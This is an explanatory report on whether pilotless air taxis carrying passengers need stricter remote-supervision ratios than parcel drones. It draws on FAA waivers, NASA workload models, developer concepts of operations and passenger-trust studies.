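# Whether passenger-carrying autonomous aircraft need stricter supervision ratios than cargo drones

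## What a supervision ratio is, and what is being compared

Companies in several countries now fly aircraft with no one on board while one person on the ground watches many of them at once. Most of these aircraft are parcel drones, which carry packages of a few kilograms to homes and businesses. Developers want to move people in a similar way, using small aircraft called air taxis that would carry a few passengers on short trips. Air taxis are usually electric and able to take off vertically.

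A remote supervisor monitors highly automated aircraft from the ground and can send them commands. The supervision ratio, written 1:N, is the number of aircraft in flight for which one supervisor is responsible at the same time, so 1:20 means one supervisor for twenty aircraft. Regulators let some parcel operators fly dozens of drones per supervisor, while Wisk, which is developing the leading US pilotless air taxi, proposes 1:3. Regulators have not settled whether carrying passengers justifies that difference, and the answer affects operators' costs. *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona* (Walsh, 2026) reports that Zipline, a US drone company, wants approval for up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson. At that scale, N largely determines how many people the company has to employ.

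Supervisors can also work as a team. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, NASA) describes an m:N operation as one in which m remote pilots manage N aircraft between them. An airliner's cockpit has a ratio of 2:1 (two pilots, one aircraft), whereas m:N operations normally have more aircraft than people. A 3:30 team differs from three people with ten drones each because, when one person has to deal with trouble on one aircraft, a colleague can take over the other nine.

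### Ceilings, claims and actual staffing

A published ratio may be a ceiling, the most aircraft per person that a regulator permits. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets ceilings in the conditions of a company's approval. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* for Christiansburg, Virginia, covered an increase from 1:2 to 1:8 in the ceiling for Wing, the drone company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Wing planned to use the eighth aircraft only when customer demand was high.

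Companies also announce ratios themselves. Zipline (2026) listed a 1:100 ratio among "key enabling approvals" in slides for a regional event of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, the United Nations aviation body), but didn't name the authority that gave the approval. Zipline may well hold such an approval, but the slide alone doesn't establish where it applies or under what conditions.

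The average number of aircraft each supervisor watches over a working day is much harder to find than the ceiling, and it can be far lower. Wing's presentation at the same event, *Wing Drone Delivery* (Raju, 2026), reported more than 1,000 deliveries a day in Logan, Australia, in 2022, and gave the drone's cruising speed as 104 km/h and its delivery range as 10 km. If 1,000 flights each went the full 10 km and back during a ten-hour day, each flight would involve about 11.5 minutes of cruising, and about 19 drones would be in the air on average. Even if one person supervised the whole site, that average would be well below a ceiling of 50.

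### What the supervisor does on a normal flight

On an air taxi flight the work starts with the plan. Software prepares the route, and the supervisor accepts it and starts the flight. Wisk's *Creating a New Role in Aviation* gives this job to a "multi-vehicle supervisor", who then monitors the flight from an operations centre. Monitoring mostly means watching a screen for departures from the plan. For Wing's drones, the FAA requires a display of each aircraft's position, altitude, speed, battery and signal strength, with an alert when performance degrades or the command link fails. (The command link is the radio connection through which the supervisor sees and commands the aircraft.)

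The supervisor also talks to air traffic control. Saephan and Sadler set out the seven calls a pilot makes when nothing goes wrong on a simulated air taxi flight from San Jose to the San Francisco Ferry Terminal. The pilot asks San Jose for a departure clearance and later reports leaving its zone, repeats the pair of calls for Palo Alto's airspace and again for San Francisco's, and then asks for permission to land.

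If a controller wants a different route, the supervisor sends the change and the aircraft flies it. Contingencies, the abnormal events that force a change of plan, are handled in a similar way. Wisk designs the aircraft to avoid other traffic and respond to system failures by itself. The supervisor can redirect it when a landing site closes or order an immediate precautionary landing, but has no stick or pedals and cannot fly the aircraft by hand.

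A parcel supervisor has fewer of these jobs. Wing says that individual flights "do not require human interaction". It says the system plans the route, checks its own health and responds to most contingencies, while the pilot oversees a whole service area. Zipline told the drone news site DroneXL that none of its flights has a live video feed or joystick piloting. Pilots do still intervene, however. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, described a pilot at the delivery company Flytrex who brought a drone back when the wind rose seconds after take-off.

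The radio calls put a limit on N that anyone can estimate. In queueing theory, a supervisor's utilisation (the share of time spent busy) is

ρ = λ × E[s]

where λ is the rate at which tasks arrive and E[s] is the average time each one takes. Saephan and Sadler took E[s] from recordings of an earlier NASA simulation in which twelve licensed pilots each managed either four or twelve air taxis. A call, including the controller's reply and the pilot's readback, took 14.6 seconds on average with four aircraft and 13.6 seconds with twelve. If a flight has seven calls and lasts T seconds, then λ = 7N/T. Assume a flight of 25 minutes, or 1,500 seconds. Four aircraft then keep the supervisor on the radio about 27% of the time, and twelve about 76%. Saephan and Sadler cite earlier findings that performance suffers when utilisation passes 70%, and also when it drops below 40%.

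This rough calculation assumes a flight time and counts only radio calls. The simulation is consistent with it, though, since the pilots rated their workload close to the top of the scale with twelve aircraft. Workload in the simulation did not differ significantly between voice, text messages and a mixture of the two, so replacing the radio may help less than one would hope.

### The ratios that parcel operators have now

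The relevant American rules for parcel drones are Part 107 and Part 135. Part 107 covers drones under 55 pounds, and the FAA can waive its limits case by case. Part 135 covers small commercial air carriers. The FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* requires companies that want to deliver small packages to operate under Part 135, with an exemption or waiver for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Zipline makes paid deliveries in Dallas under a Part 135 certificate and an exemption, according to the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (2025).

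The highest limit on drones per pilot in an FAA document is Wing's. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), which took effect on 2 September 2025, allows one Wing pilot to operate up to 100 drones at no more than 400 feet. The previous waiver, a *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) issued in May, allowed 50, and only over areas closed to the public. Beyond the pilot's sight, no flight under the September waiver may carry other people's property for payment, so it doesn't cover ordinary paid deliveries. For those, Raju gave Wing's Part 135 ratio as 1:32, with a further limit of six launch sites per pilot. In Australia the ratio is 1:50, which Warwick also reported in *Australia Leads Wing's Latest Drone Delivery Expansion* for the trade magazine Aviation Week.

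Other operators have much lower numbers of drones per pilot. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for Manna, effective from 10 August 2026, permits ten drones per pilot below 210 feet and again rules out carriage for payment. Zipline, whose slides gave a ratio of 1:100, also holds a *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) that caps a pilot at ten drones at two named sites, where some flights go far above 400 feet and observers must watch the sky. One Flytrex pilot oversees up to ten drones at his busiest, but that figure is neither a legal limit nor an average.

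The parcel-drone ratio to compare with Wisk's 1:3 is therefore somewhere between 1:10 and 1:100, depending on the company, the site and the legal basis. For paid delivery in the United States, 1:32 is the best-documented ratio, though it comes from Wing's own slides. The parcel ratios were all approved individually. The FAA's general rule for flights beyond line of sight, Part 108, was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

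### Why the raw gap proves little

The gap between 1:32 and 1:3 is not necessarily due to carrying people, because some aircraft with nobody on board also fly at low ratios. In March 2024 the FAA let one operator fly three crop-spraying drones at a time, within sight and at night, according to *UAS "Advanced Operations" Exemptions* (2024) from NAAA, the crop-dusting pilots' association. Las Vegas police received approval in September 2025 for one pilot to oversee up to four drones, according to *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, a post by the manufacturer, Skydio. Wing went from 1:2 to 1:32 on paid deliveries while carrying the same sort of parcel.

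Parcel drones and air taxis also differ in nearly everything that makes supervision easy or hard. Wing's drone weighs 5.3 kg, and its airframe breaks up on impact. Zipline's newer model weighs about 63 pounds (29 kg) loaded, flies at about 330 feet, and carries parachutes for both the aircraft and its delivery pod. A typical air taxi design weighs two to three tonnes and, at equal speed, would hit the ground with roughly a hundred times the energy of Zipline's drone. The FAA requires every drone under Wing's 1:100 waiver to have an independent flight termination system for use when the command system fails. Bringing a 5 kg drone down early is a tolerable response to many problems, but bringing down an aircraft of several tonnes over a city would be catastrophic for the people below, even if it carried only cargo.

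The airspace matters as much. Daleo reported in Flying magazine in 2024 that Zipline and Wing use shared traffic software to keep their own drones apart below 400 feet in Dallas, under FAA oversight. No controller has to clear each flight. An air taxi crossing San Francisco's airspace needs those seven calls, and with 100 aircraft, the calls alone would take more than six times the hours available.

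Uncrewed freighters at least as heavy as an air taxi help to separate these effects from the effect of carrying passengers. *PAAV Concept Document* (Hayashi, Idris and colleagues, NASA, 2022) studies regional cargo flights by such aircraft, mostly turboprops, under m:N supervision. The aircraft would use ordinary airports and fly under instrument flight rules, with controllers directing them along cleared routes.

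| | Parcel drone | Uncrewed freighter | Air taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5.3 kg (Wing) to about 29 kg loaded (Zipline) | About 4 to 23 tonnes for common turboprops | Typically two to three tonnes |
| Height | Usually below 400 ft | Thousands of feet | 600 to 1,100 ft in NASA's simulation |
| Airspace | Low-level, with operators separating their own drones | Shared with crewed aircraft, between airports with runways | Controlled airspace over a city, between small landing sites |
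| Air traffic control | Little or no contact on a routine flight | Contact through most of the flight | Seven calls per flight in NASA's simulation |
| A crash on a populated area | Can injure or kill someone underneath | Can kill many people on the ground | Can kill people on the ground and everyone on board |
| People on board | None | None | Up to four in Wisk's design |
| Supervision ratio | 1:32 for paid US delivery (Wing) | m:N, under study at NASA | 1:3 (Wisk's proposal) |

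The first two columns differ in almost everything except the number of people on board, which is zero in both. Much of the gap between a parcel drone's ratio and an air taxi's would therefore remain if the air taxi carried mail. By the rough radio arithmetic above, a supervisor of flights like the simulated one reaches 70% utilisation at about eleven aircraft, whatever they carry, which accounts for most of the drop from 100. The remaining drop from eleven to three could be due to the work of handling contingencies, a developer's caution with a new system, or the passengers.

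A fair comparison changes only what the aircraft carries. Suppose the same aircraft flies from San Jose to San Francisco with four crates in the cabin on Monday and four people on Tuesday. The motors, the software, the calls to controllers, the chance of a closed landing site and the danger to people on the ground are the same on both days. If one supervisor can safely watch six such flights on Monday, a lower number on Tuesday has to be justified by the presence of people in the cabin. Hayashi and colleagues made the same distinction when they allowed that the concept might later extend to passengers but set aside the "additional elements" unique to carrying them.

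A regulator could set N, the number of aircraft per supervisor, in two ways. It could require a lower N for any flight with passengers, simply because they are passengers, however capable the aircraft became. To defend that rule, it would need a reason that still applies when passenger and cargo flights create equal workloads. Alternatively, it could base N on measured workload and proven automation, regardless of payload. Saephan and Sadler report a suggestion from NASA's working group on multi-vehicle operations that partly supports this second approach: a supervisor's workload depends more on the number of exceptions needing a human than on N itself. The two approaches can still produce the same N. If passengers fall ill, panic or call the ground for help, they create additional exceptions, so a rule based only on workload would also set a lower N for passenger flights.

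## The work that passengers add for people on the ground

If the imagined flight from San Jose carries four people instead of four crates, there are passengers to brief, calm down or help out of the door, and this work starts before take-off.

### The jobs that come with people

Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023), developed with its subsidiary Wisk, gives most of the early jobs to staff at the vertiport, where air taxis land, load and recharge. Hospitality staff give the safety briefing, usually as a video. A ground crew checks that passengers are secure, as it does for cargo. Unlike a secured crate, though, a passenger can unbuckle at 1,000 feet. A sensor could detect this and trigger a message, but someone may still have to speak to the passenger.

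Playing the briefing is easier than making sure that passengers understand it. An FAA circular on passenger briefings for commercial carriers covers how to measure comprehension and includes a sample post-flight survey. A supervisor in a distant operations centre can confirm that a video has played, but is unlikely to notice that one passenger didn't follow it.

Passengers also ask questions. The German research project HorizonUAM put 30 people in a simulated air taxi cabin. According to *Can Urban Air Mobility become reality* (2023), they most wanted to know the travel time, any change of route because of obstacles or traffic, and the route itself, all of which a screen can show.

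The remaining jobs are harder to automate because they involve events that can change the flight, such as a passenger falling ill, two passengers fighting, a smell of smoke in the cabin, or a frightened passenger demanding to land at once. If the aircraft has to come down early, passengers need to know when to brace and how to get out. Boeing specifies who handles the briefing, boarding and doors, and who looks after passengers' health. The other rows of this table are a judgement based on who would have the necessary information and authority.

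| Job | Machine or other person | What is left for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Safety briefing | Video, with staff at the vertiport | Check that passengers received it |
| Seat belts and doors | Sensors and ground crew; a remote voice if someone unbuckles in flight | Nothing, unless a door fault affects the flight |
| Questions | Cabin screen; remote hospitality staff for the rest | Nothing |
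| Illness | Remote hospitality staff, with a doctor on call | Approve a diversion and arrange it with air traffic control |
| Disorder | Remote hospitality staff can talk, but can't pull people apart | Approve a landing where police can meet the aircraft |
| Smoke in the cabin | Detectors, a fire extinguisher, onboard software | Decide whether to override the software's choice of landing site |
| Request to land at once | A button and onboard software; remote staff to ask why | Confirm or refuse |
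| Instructions before an emergency landing | Recorded message; remote staff to repeat and adapt it | Pass on when and where the aircraft will land |
| Leaving the aircraft | Staff at a vertiport; a remote voice anywhere else | Confirm that the motors are off |

### Splitting the job

These jobs need not lower the supervision ratio if someone other than the supervisor can do them, which is the developers' main reply. Boeing puts separate "remote passenger hospitality" staff in the operations centre, alongside the supervisors and the fleet managers who schedule flights. The hospitality staff introduce themselves once passengers are seated, answer the help button, give safety messages throughout the flight, and are responsible for passengers' health during and after an emergency. The supervisor's only routine duty towards passengers is to verify that they have had the briefing.

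Wisk describes the same arrangement in *Putting the Human into Autonomous Flight with Human Oversight*, which lists a fleet manager, a supervisor, a hospitality manager and a ground crew. Aerospace America's *Wisk shares details of its nearly autonomous concept of operations*, based on an interview with Wisk's head of autonomy, Jon Lovegren, likens the remote hospitality agents to flight attendants. The agents would handle safety, weather and medical problems, and the supervisor would speak to passengers only in extreme circumstances.

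Boeing also lists onboard medical emergencies as a contingency, along with a lost command link and a propulsion failure. In each case, software on the aircraft normally starts the response, such as a diversion, and notifies the supervisor, who can override it while the link works. But the aircraft has no obvious way of detecting a heart attack until a passenger presses the help button, so the response to one probably begins with a conversation instead of an automatic action.

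A good argument for separating passenger support from flight supervision is that talking someone through chest pain and rerouting an aircraft take different skills, and an operator can train different people for each. Williams, Hu and Mofle (2023) came to a similar view in *UAS Air Carrier Operations Survey*, a staffing study for the FAA's Civil Aerospace Medical Institute. They point out that on many small commercial flights today, the pilot briefs passengers, helps them in and out, and keeps an eye on them. They expect that a separate crew member will have to interact with passengers when the pilot is on the ground, because the pilot may not be able to do so at all.

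That view rests on their reasoning, because the survey has almost nothing on air taxis. The survey team emailed about 2,400 people who worked with drones, hoped for 220 participants and got 173. Only eight said that their organisation planned to run pilotless air taxis. Five or six people answered the questions about help with boarding, briefings and talking to passengers. Only two answered the questions about cabin equipment. Both expected an emergency call button, a fire extinguisher and a switch that makes the aircraft land immediately, but they disagreed about oxygen masks. The most relevant question here, how many air taxis one person should be allowed to monitor, also had only two answers. Williams and colleagues call the group too small to represent the industry.

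They also warn that people on the ground don't feel what passengers feel and may misread their state of mind. This counts against the split as much as for it, because hospitality staff sit in the same operations centre as the supervisor and would have the same problem.

### What the calls would cost

Suppose an operator did not split the job, and the supervisor took every call from the cabin. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measurements. Each flight lasts 20 minutes, one flight in ten produces a call, and a call takes three minutes. If N aircraft are always in the air, the share of the supervisor's time that goes on calls is

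N × (0.1 × 3) / 20 = 0.015 × N

At 1:3 that is 4.5% of the supervisor's time, and at 1:20 it is 30%.

At the low end, passenger calls add little to the supervisor's workload. If the earlier radio estimate is applied to a 20-minute flight, calls to controllers take 7.9% of the supervisor's time per aircraft, so a ninth aircraft pushes the supervisor past the 70% danger level. Passenger calls raise the share to 9.4%, which lowers the limit from eight aircraft to seven. On these assumptions, that reduction is far too small to explain a proposed ratio of 1:3.

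At 1:20, radio calls alone would take more time than the supervisor has. That ratio would not be workable unless automation first removed most of the radio traffic, which Boeing expects to happen before supervisors handle far more than three aircraft. After that, a 30% load from passengers could be the largest part of the supervisor's remaining work. Better automation of the flying would therefore increase the effect of passengers on N, if the supervisor is the one answering them.

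Separate hospitality staff avoid this, and few are needed. With 60 aircraft in the air, the same assumptions give an average of 0.9 calls in progress at any moment. If calls arrive at random, the standard call-centre formula, Erlang C, implies that about 28% of callers would wait with two hospitality staff on duty, and about 7% with three. An operator with 20 supervisors at 1:3 would need only three more people. An operator at 1:20 would have three supervisors, so adding three hospitality staff would double the number of people in its operations centre. It would then have one person for every ten aircraft, but could still truthfully report a supervision ratio of 1:20.

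### When every cabin calls at once

All of these figures are calculated as if calls were independent. Even so, overlap grows quickly with the number of aircraft per supervisor. During a three-minute call, the chance that someone in another aircraft also calls is about 3% for a supervisor with three aircraft and about 25% for one with 20.

Turbulence makes calls arrive together. If rough air crosses a city and passengers in half of those 60 cabins press the help button within a minute, the three hospitality staff will have ten calls each, and the last callers will wait 27 minutes, which is longer than the flight. A supervisor handling calls for 20 aircraft would face the same queue. With three aircraft, the last caller would wait six minutes even if all three cabins called. One such afternoon would barely change a monthly average, although that is when passengers most need an answer.

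A closed vertiport is worse for the supervisor because the flying becomes harder just as passengers want to know why their aircraft has turned. Every aircraft bound for that site needs somewhere else to land. Boeing has the fleet manager coordinate the response across the network, but the supervisor still has authority over each aircraft and may have several diversions to approve.

Much of the surge is avoidable. A single recorded message to all the affected cabins would explain the change of route, one of the things passengers in the HorizonUAM simulator most wanted to know about. The operator could also let passengers say what kind of help they need when they press the button, so that someone whose husband has collapsed doesn't wait behind someone asking why the aircraft turned. The few remaining calls would come from people who are ill or panicking, and these are the calls most likely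 to end up with the supervisor.

### Where the split breaks down

If a passenger collapses halfway through a flight, a companion can press the call button and a hospitality manager will answer. Global Aerospace's *Managing In-Flight Emergencies in the Age of Advanced Air Mobility* recommends giving passengers access to a doctor on the ground and deciding in advance how to choose a landing site. The aircraft could fly to the closest medical facility or to the closest place where an ambulance can meet it, and these may be in different directions.

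Developers are less clear about who then makes the decision. Wisk's *Your Questions, Answered* describes hospitality managers who "will direct the aircraft" to continue or to use another vertiport, and who arrange for emergency services to meet it. On the same page, Wisk calls the supervisor the pilot-in-command, the person with final responsibility for the flight. Boeing also gives the supervisor the final say on route changes, but has onboard software start the response to a medical emergency. The three accounts are consistent if the manager recommends, the supervisor approves and the software flies. But then the supervisor has to decide based on a second-hand medical report, get a new clearance from air traffic control and make sure the other vertiport has room, none of which a cargo flight needs.

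This one task probably shouldn't lower N by much. Boeing plans for flights of 30 minutes or less. Halfway through a 20-minute flight, the destination is ten minutes away, and a site five minutes closer may be a worse choice if no ambulance is waiting there. An operator could make "continue, and send the ambulance to the destination" the default, with a few exceptions agreed beforehand, so that most cases need only a quick confirmation from the supervisor.

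An emergency that affects the aircraft and the cabin together is more difficult. Minor failures needn't affect the cabin. Lovegren told Aerospace America that one of the aircraft's 12 rotors could fail "and passengers would never know". But if a battery warning appears on the supervisor's screen just as a passenger tells a hospitality manager about a burning smell, the supervisor needs to know what the passenger can see, because thick smoke from under the floor is a reason to land in the nearest open space, while a smouldering phone may not be. The manager needs to know when and where the aircraft will land, to tell people when to brace. They have to exchange this information while each is already busy with someone else.

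Splitting the work makes this exchange necessary. Pilots and cabin crew on an airliner have to talk in the same way, but the pilots have only one aircraft to think about. Boeing's answer is to let the supervisor hand the other aircraft to colleagues. That means handing over two aircraft at 1:3 and nineteen at 1:20, and the colleagues have to take in the state of each one. If the cause affects several aircraft, as a storm would, the colleagues may have emergencies of their own. A panicking passenger can also turn a cabin problem into a flight problem. The trade publication AIN (2023) quoted a warning that "the wrong type of medical event could cause a safety concern for the flight", and noted that there would be no crew member in the back.

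When the command link fails, the supervisor can no longer override the aircraft. If the cabin's voice connection uses the same link, passengers also lose contact with the hospitality staff. A passenger who smells smoke can then act only through equipment on board. Developers have described that equipment inconsistently. Boeing has a help button that passengers can also use to trigger a contingency or emergency response, whereas Aerospace America reported that passengers on Wisk's aircraft would have no ability to intervene, in an emergency or otherwise. Without such a button, the cabin depends entirely on detectors and software during a lost link. But a button lets a drunk or frightened passenger force a landing unless someone on the ground checks the request first, which is impossible while the link is down.

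A good emergency button is useless to a passenger who can't find it. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), a study of driverless taxis, reports that the SOS button in Pony.ai's cars was in an inconspicuous place above the front passenger seat, and that nothing in the car explained it. One participant complained that the ride began without any emergency instructions. When one of the researchers contacted remote staff about an incident during a ride, the staff did not explain what had happened. An operator could fix these design and service failures without changing N.

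The last job is getting people out, which is much harder away from a vertiport. On a normal flight, staff open the doors after landing. But Boeing's emergency landing zones include places such as golf courses, chosen because few people are likely to be there, so no staff would be on site. Hospitality staff would have to guide people out by voice, which could be very difficult for some passengers. A blind participant in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), a study of driverless vehicles, worried about being locked in after an accident and unable to find a way out. Wisk expects passengers who use wheelchairs or walkers to move into their seats themselves, with ground crew on hand for boarding, but no crew would be on a golf course to help them get out.

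Driverless cars have already had trouble after stopping safely. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a review of driverless-car failures, found that many incidents required first responders to contact remote staff or switch off the self-driving system by hand. An air taxi in a field would need something similar, since rescuers would want confirmation that the motors couldn't restart. Boeing gives that check to the supervisor and the ground crew, and keeps the supervisor responsible for the aircraft until the flight report is complete. By the usual definition, an aircraft on the ground no longer counts towards N, so a supervisor could have a full set of aircraft in the air while four passengers climb out of another in a field. An operator who takes passengers seriously would count that aircraft until everybody is safely away.

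The car studies and the cabin simulator cover what passengers want and what confuses them, but not how often they call or how long each call lasts, which the call-load example needs. Supervisors' workload is easier to measure. AIN (2026) reported in July that Wisk had recorded response times, situational awareness and mental workload in a simulator test. To measure the work that passengers add, a test like that would have to run the same traffic twice, with and without calls from the cabins.

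## Comfort and reassurance as reasons for a stricter ratio

Even if hospitality staff answered every call from the cabin, someone could still argue that each supervisor should watch fewer passenger aircraft than cargo drones because passengers find it reassuring. This argument usually combines three claims that each need different evidence.

The demand claim is that passengers won't board unless somebody on the ground is watching their aircraft in particular. Supporting it would require evidence that bookings, or at least stated intentions to book, fall as N, the number of aircraft per supervisor, rises. The safety claim is that frightened passengers do dangerous things, such as unbuckling, forcing a door or demanding a landing in a bad place. Supporting it would require a count of such acts per thousand flights and some sign that a lower N reduces them. The entitlement claim is that an operator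 owes its passengers somebody's attention, whether or not they are afraid. A survey couldn't settle that, because it depends on what a carrier owes to people who can't get out. Only the safety claim gives a safety regulator a direct reason to limit N.

### Would people refuse to board?

Many people say they would refuse to fly without a pilot on board, but the share varies a lot with the question. Nusca (2017) reported in Fortune that 54% of passengers in a survey by the bank UBS would refuse to board a remote-controlled airliner. AirlineRatings' *Public not so scared of autonomous aircraft* describes a survey in which 71% had no fears about taking off without a pilot.

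The *Study on the societal acceptance of Urban Air Mobility in Europe* (2021), which the consultancy McKinsey carried out for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), polled 4,000 people in six metropolitan areas. AIN reported that 83% had a positive initial attitude and 71% were willing to try the services. Those services included parcel delivery and flights with a pilot, so the figures provide little evidence about supervision. EASA also defined an autonomous aircraft as one flying without "a dedicated pilot". By that definition, air taxis supervised at 1:3 and at 1:50 both seem to be autonomous.

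Surveys from 2025 and 2026 don't address the question any more directly. Honeywell (2025), an aircraft equipment supplier, found that 98% of 1,000 US airline passengers would consider taking an air taxi, but it described piloted ones. The 2026 surveys are about driverless cars, which only 5% of Americans had ridden in by February, according to the Pew Research Center. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes a March survey of 2,081 people in which 53% were unwilling to use a robotaxi, and trust stayed limited even when the question assumed the cars were completely safe. If air taxi passengers feel the same way, no supervision ratio will persuade the most reluctant of them.

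Experiments are more useful, because researchers can change who is in charge of the aircraft and keep most other things the same. In *Ready for take-off*, Janotta and Hogreve (2024) put 261 people through a short air taxi trip in virtual reality, half of them with a pilot on board. The pilot raised trust modestly (a standardised effect of 0.20, where 0 means no effect). People with more trust were less anxious, enjoyed the flight more and were more inclined to use air taxis. Multiplying the effects along each of these paths and adding the results gives a total effect of the pilot on intention to use air taxis of only about 0.09. Janotta and Hogreve conclude that some form of human supervision will be crucial, especially for people who dislike risk, and advise companies to explore remote supervision. But neither this experiment nor their online follow-up with 341 people included a remote supervisor.

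No researchers seem to have published an experiment in which they told passengers how many aircraft their supervisor was watching. Two NASA researchers, Chancey and Politowicz (2020), came closest in *Public Trust and Acceptance for Concepts of Remotely Operated Urban Air Mobility*, where they told some of their 200 American participants that the person on the ground would monitor "many" aircraft. Each participant read one of five descriptions and rated their intention to use the service from 1 to 100.

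| Who is in charge | Aircraft per person | Mean intention to use |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot on board | One | 55.6 |
| Remote pilot, with sole responsibility for operating the aircraft | One | 46.7 |
| Dedicated remote operator, supported by automation | One | 56.6 |
| Remote operator of automated aircraft, able to take control in an emergency | "Many" | 53.0 |
| System manager, who only sends updates to the automation | "Many" | 48.7 |

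The dedicated operator scored 3.7 points higher than the operator of many aircraft, as the demand claim predicts. With about 40 people in each group, though, the standard error of that difference is about 7.6 points, so there may be no difference. A study would need roughly 1,300 people per group to detect a gap this small reliably. The two descriptions also differed in how much the automation did, and Chancey and Politowicz compared each group only with the group that had a pilot on board. People had less confidence in how the operator of many aircraft would do the job than in how the onboard pilot would, which lowered their intention to fly by just under four points.

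The remote pilot who gave a single aircraft undivided attention scored lowest. That gap is also noisy, but it gives some reason to doubt that passengers mainly want a low N.

Having someone with them might also reassure passengers. Aerospace America described a study by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton in which 77% of participants felt they could be persuaded to fly if a pilot or a flight attendant were on board. A flight attendant can't fly the aircraft, so some participants may have wanted company more than a pilot.

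In *Experiencing Urban Air Mobility*, Papenfuss, Stolz and colleagues (2023) compared passengers' comfort with and without a flight attendant in the HorizonUAM cabin simulator. Thirty participants took a simulated ten-minute airport shuttle across Hamburg under both conditions and rated their comfort about the same. Some disliked the attendant's company and compared it to sharing a lift with another person. Twenty of the 30 could imagine flying without a pilot on board.

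Comfort ratings fell on a later flight that included a call from the control centre about a diversion. People with an attendant gave somewhat better ratings then, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.086). Of the 13 people who said the diversion made them uncomfortable, nine blamed the prospect of finishing the journey by train. Papenfuss and colleagues warn that a sample this size can reveal only large effects.

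### Passengers on real pilotless flights

People who have flown without a pilot would give better evidence than people imagining it. The Chinese company EHang has carried passengers in the EH216-S, a two-seat pilotless aircraft certified by Chinese regulators. Zhu (2024) reported in China Daily's *Passenger aircraft without pilot make debut in 2 cities* that officials and residents took the first commercial demonstration flights, in Guangzhou and Hefei in December 2023. They were invited guests and, according to FLYING's *EHang Makes World's First Commercial Electric Air Taxi Flight*, flew for free. Their flights are weak evidence about demand, since anyone too nervous could decline the invitation.

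The Guangzhou government later reported more than 60,000 safe flights and expected ticket sales to follow. EHang is based in the city, which promotes the industry, and a count of flights doesn't show how passengers felt. Independent surveys of EHang's passengers are hard to find. Repeat bookings by paying customers would be even better evidence than surveys, especially if some of those customers knew the supervision ratio.

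### Do frightened passengers behave unsafely?

The experiments above measured comfort, trust and intentions, not unsafe acts. They probably also missed the people most likely to panic. The volunteers in the HorizonUAM simulator averaged 0.38 on a fear-of-flying scale from 0 to 4, and Papenfuss and colleagues point out that people with a strong fear of flying were unlikely to take part. The volunteers most feared strong vibration in turbulence, which the simulator couldn't reproduce because its cabin didn't move.

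Small samples can't rule out rare behaviour. If something never happens in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. If forty passengers all behaved perfectly, the rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 7.5%. If 60,000 passenger flights produced no dangerous act, the limit would be about 1 in 20,000. An operator with regular traffic could supply this evidence by recording every unfastened belt and needless emergency call, and letting the regulator check the records.

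Suppose one flight in 1,000 did produce a dangerous panic, and each flight lasted 20 minutes. A supervisor would face one about every 111 hours at 1:3 and every 17 hours at 1:20. Even the higher frequency is manageable. Whether the supervisor can help matters more than how often panics occur. Hospitality staff can talk to the passenger, so the supervisor mainly has to approve an early landing, and someone with three aircraft would probably do this faster than someone with twenty. That is a reason to assign fewer aircraft per supervisor, but a limit based on workload would already allow for it.

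A lower N might also prevent panics if it calmed passengers. But passengers can't see into the operations centre, so a lower N can calm them only if someone tells them about it or if it means that someone answers them sooner.

### Reassurance without a lower ratio

A face or a voice may reassure passengers at lower cost than a stricter ratio. Johnson (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing User Trust in Urban Air Mobility Autonomous Passenger Systems*, gave 40 people two simulated flights, first without a cabin display and then with one. On the second flight, ten people saw flight information, ten heard a remote pilot called Captain Wright, and twenty saw him on video. Half of the video group saw him in uniform in what looked like a control tower, and the other half saw him in a polo shirt in an office. He used the same script each time.

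The uniformed captain significantly raised trust in the aircraft, even though he was a recording and wasn't watching any aircraft. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had ten people, many of them students. But the effect seems unlikely to have come from the amount of supervision, since the two videos differed only in clothing and scenery.

It is less clear whether a voice alone is enough. Johnson concludes that a voice alone produced the least trust, although in the results, trust in the display was lowest among people who saw the casually dressed captain. Participants who were slow to adopt new technology were more likely to want a remote operator they could hear. In the HorizonUAM study, people also liked being able to call the ground crew at any time.

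Wisk's hospitality managers could supply that voice. In the earlier example with 60 aircraft, three of them could answer the calls, while moving from 1:20 to 1:3 would take 17 more supervisors. The extra supervisors would be a very expensive way to reassure passengers, who might never notice them.

### What an operator owes its passengers

An operator could owe passengers attention even if all of them were calm, because they have given up control, they can't stop and get out, and some may be children or too ill to press a button. People also ride alone in lifts, where the owner provides an alarm that connects them to a person, but nobody watches each lift. If an air taxi operator owes something similar, the natural rule is a maximum time to answer, perhaps 30 seconds. A supervisor with three aircraft could miss that limit while dealing with one of them, while a hospitality team covering sixty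 could meet it.

The comparison with a lift isn't perfect, because a stopped lift is usually safe and an air taxi has to keep flying until it lands. Passengers may reasonably expect that someone who can change the flight will be free to do so when they need it. This stronger claim limits how many aircraft one person can supervise, but people underneath the aircraft have much the same claim, even when it carries only cargo.

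Passengers also have a good claim to know how many aircraft each supervisor monitors. Captain Wright told people that he would be monitoring "your aircraft's operations" and never mentioned any others. If a real operator played that message while the captain watched twenty aircraft, passengers would feel reassured because they had misunderstood the service. A regulator could ban such messages and require operators to state the ratio when they sell a ticket, without imposing a stricter ratio.

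### From discomfort to a rule

Even if better studies found that people much prefer 1:3 to 1:20, that alone would not justify a legal limit, because companies that lose customers over the ratio have a reason to respond on their own. They could assign fewer aircraft to each supervisor and advertise it, or charge extra for flights with a dedicated supervisor. If 1:20 is safe, passengers who don't mind it could take the cheaper flight. This only works if passengers know the ratio, which is another reason to make companies disclose it.

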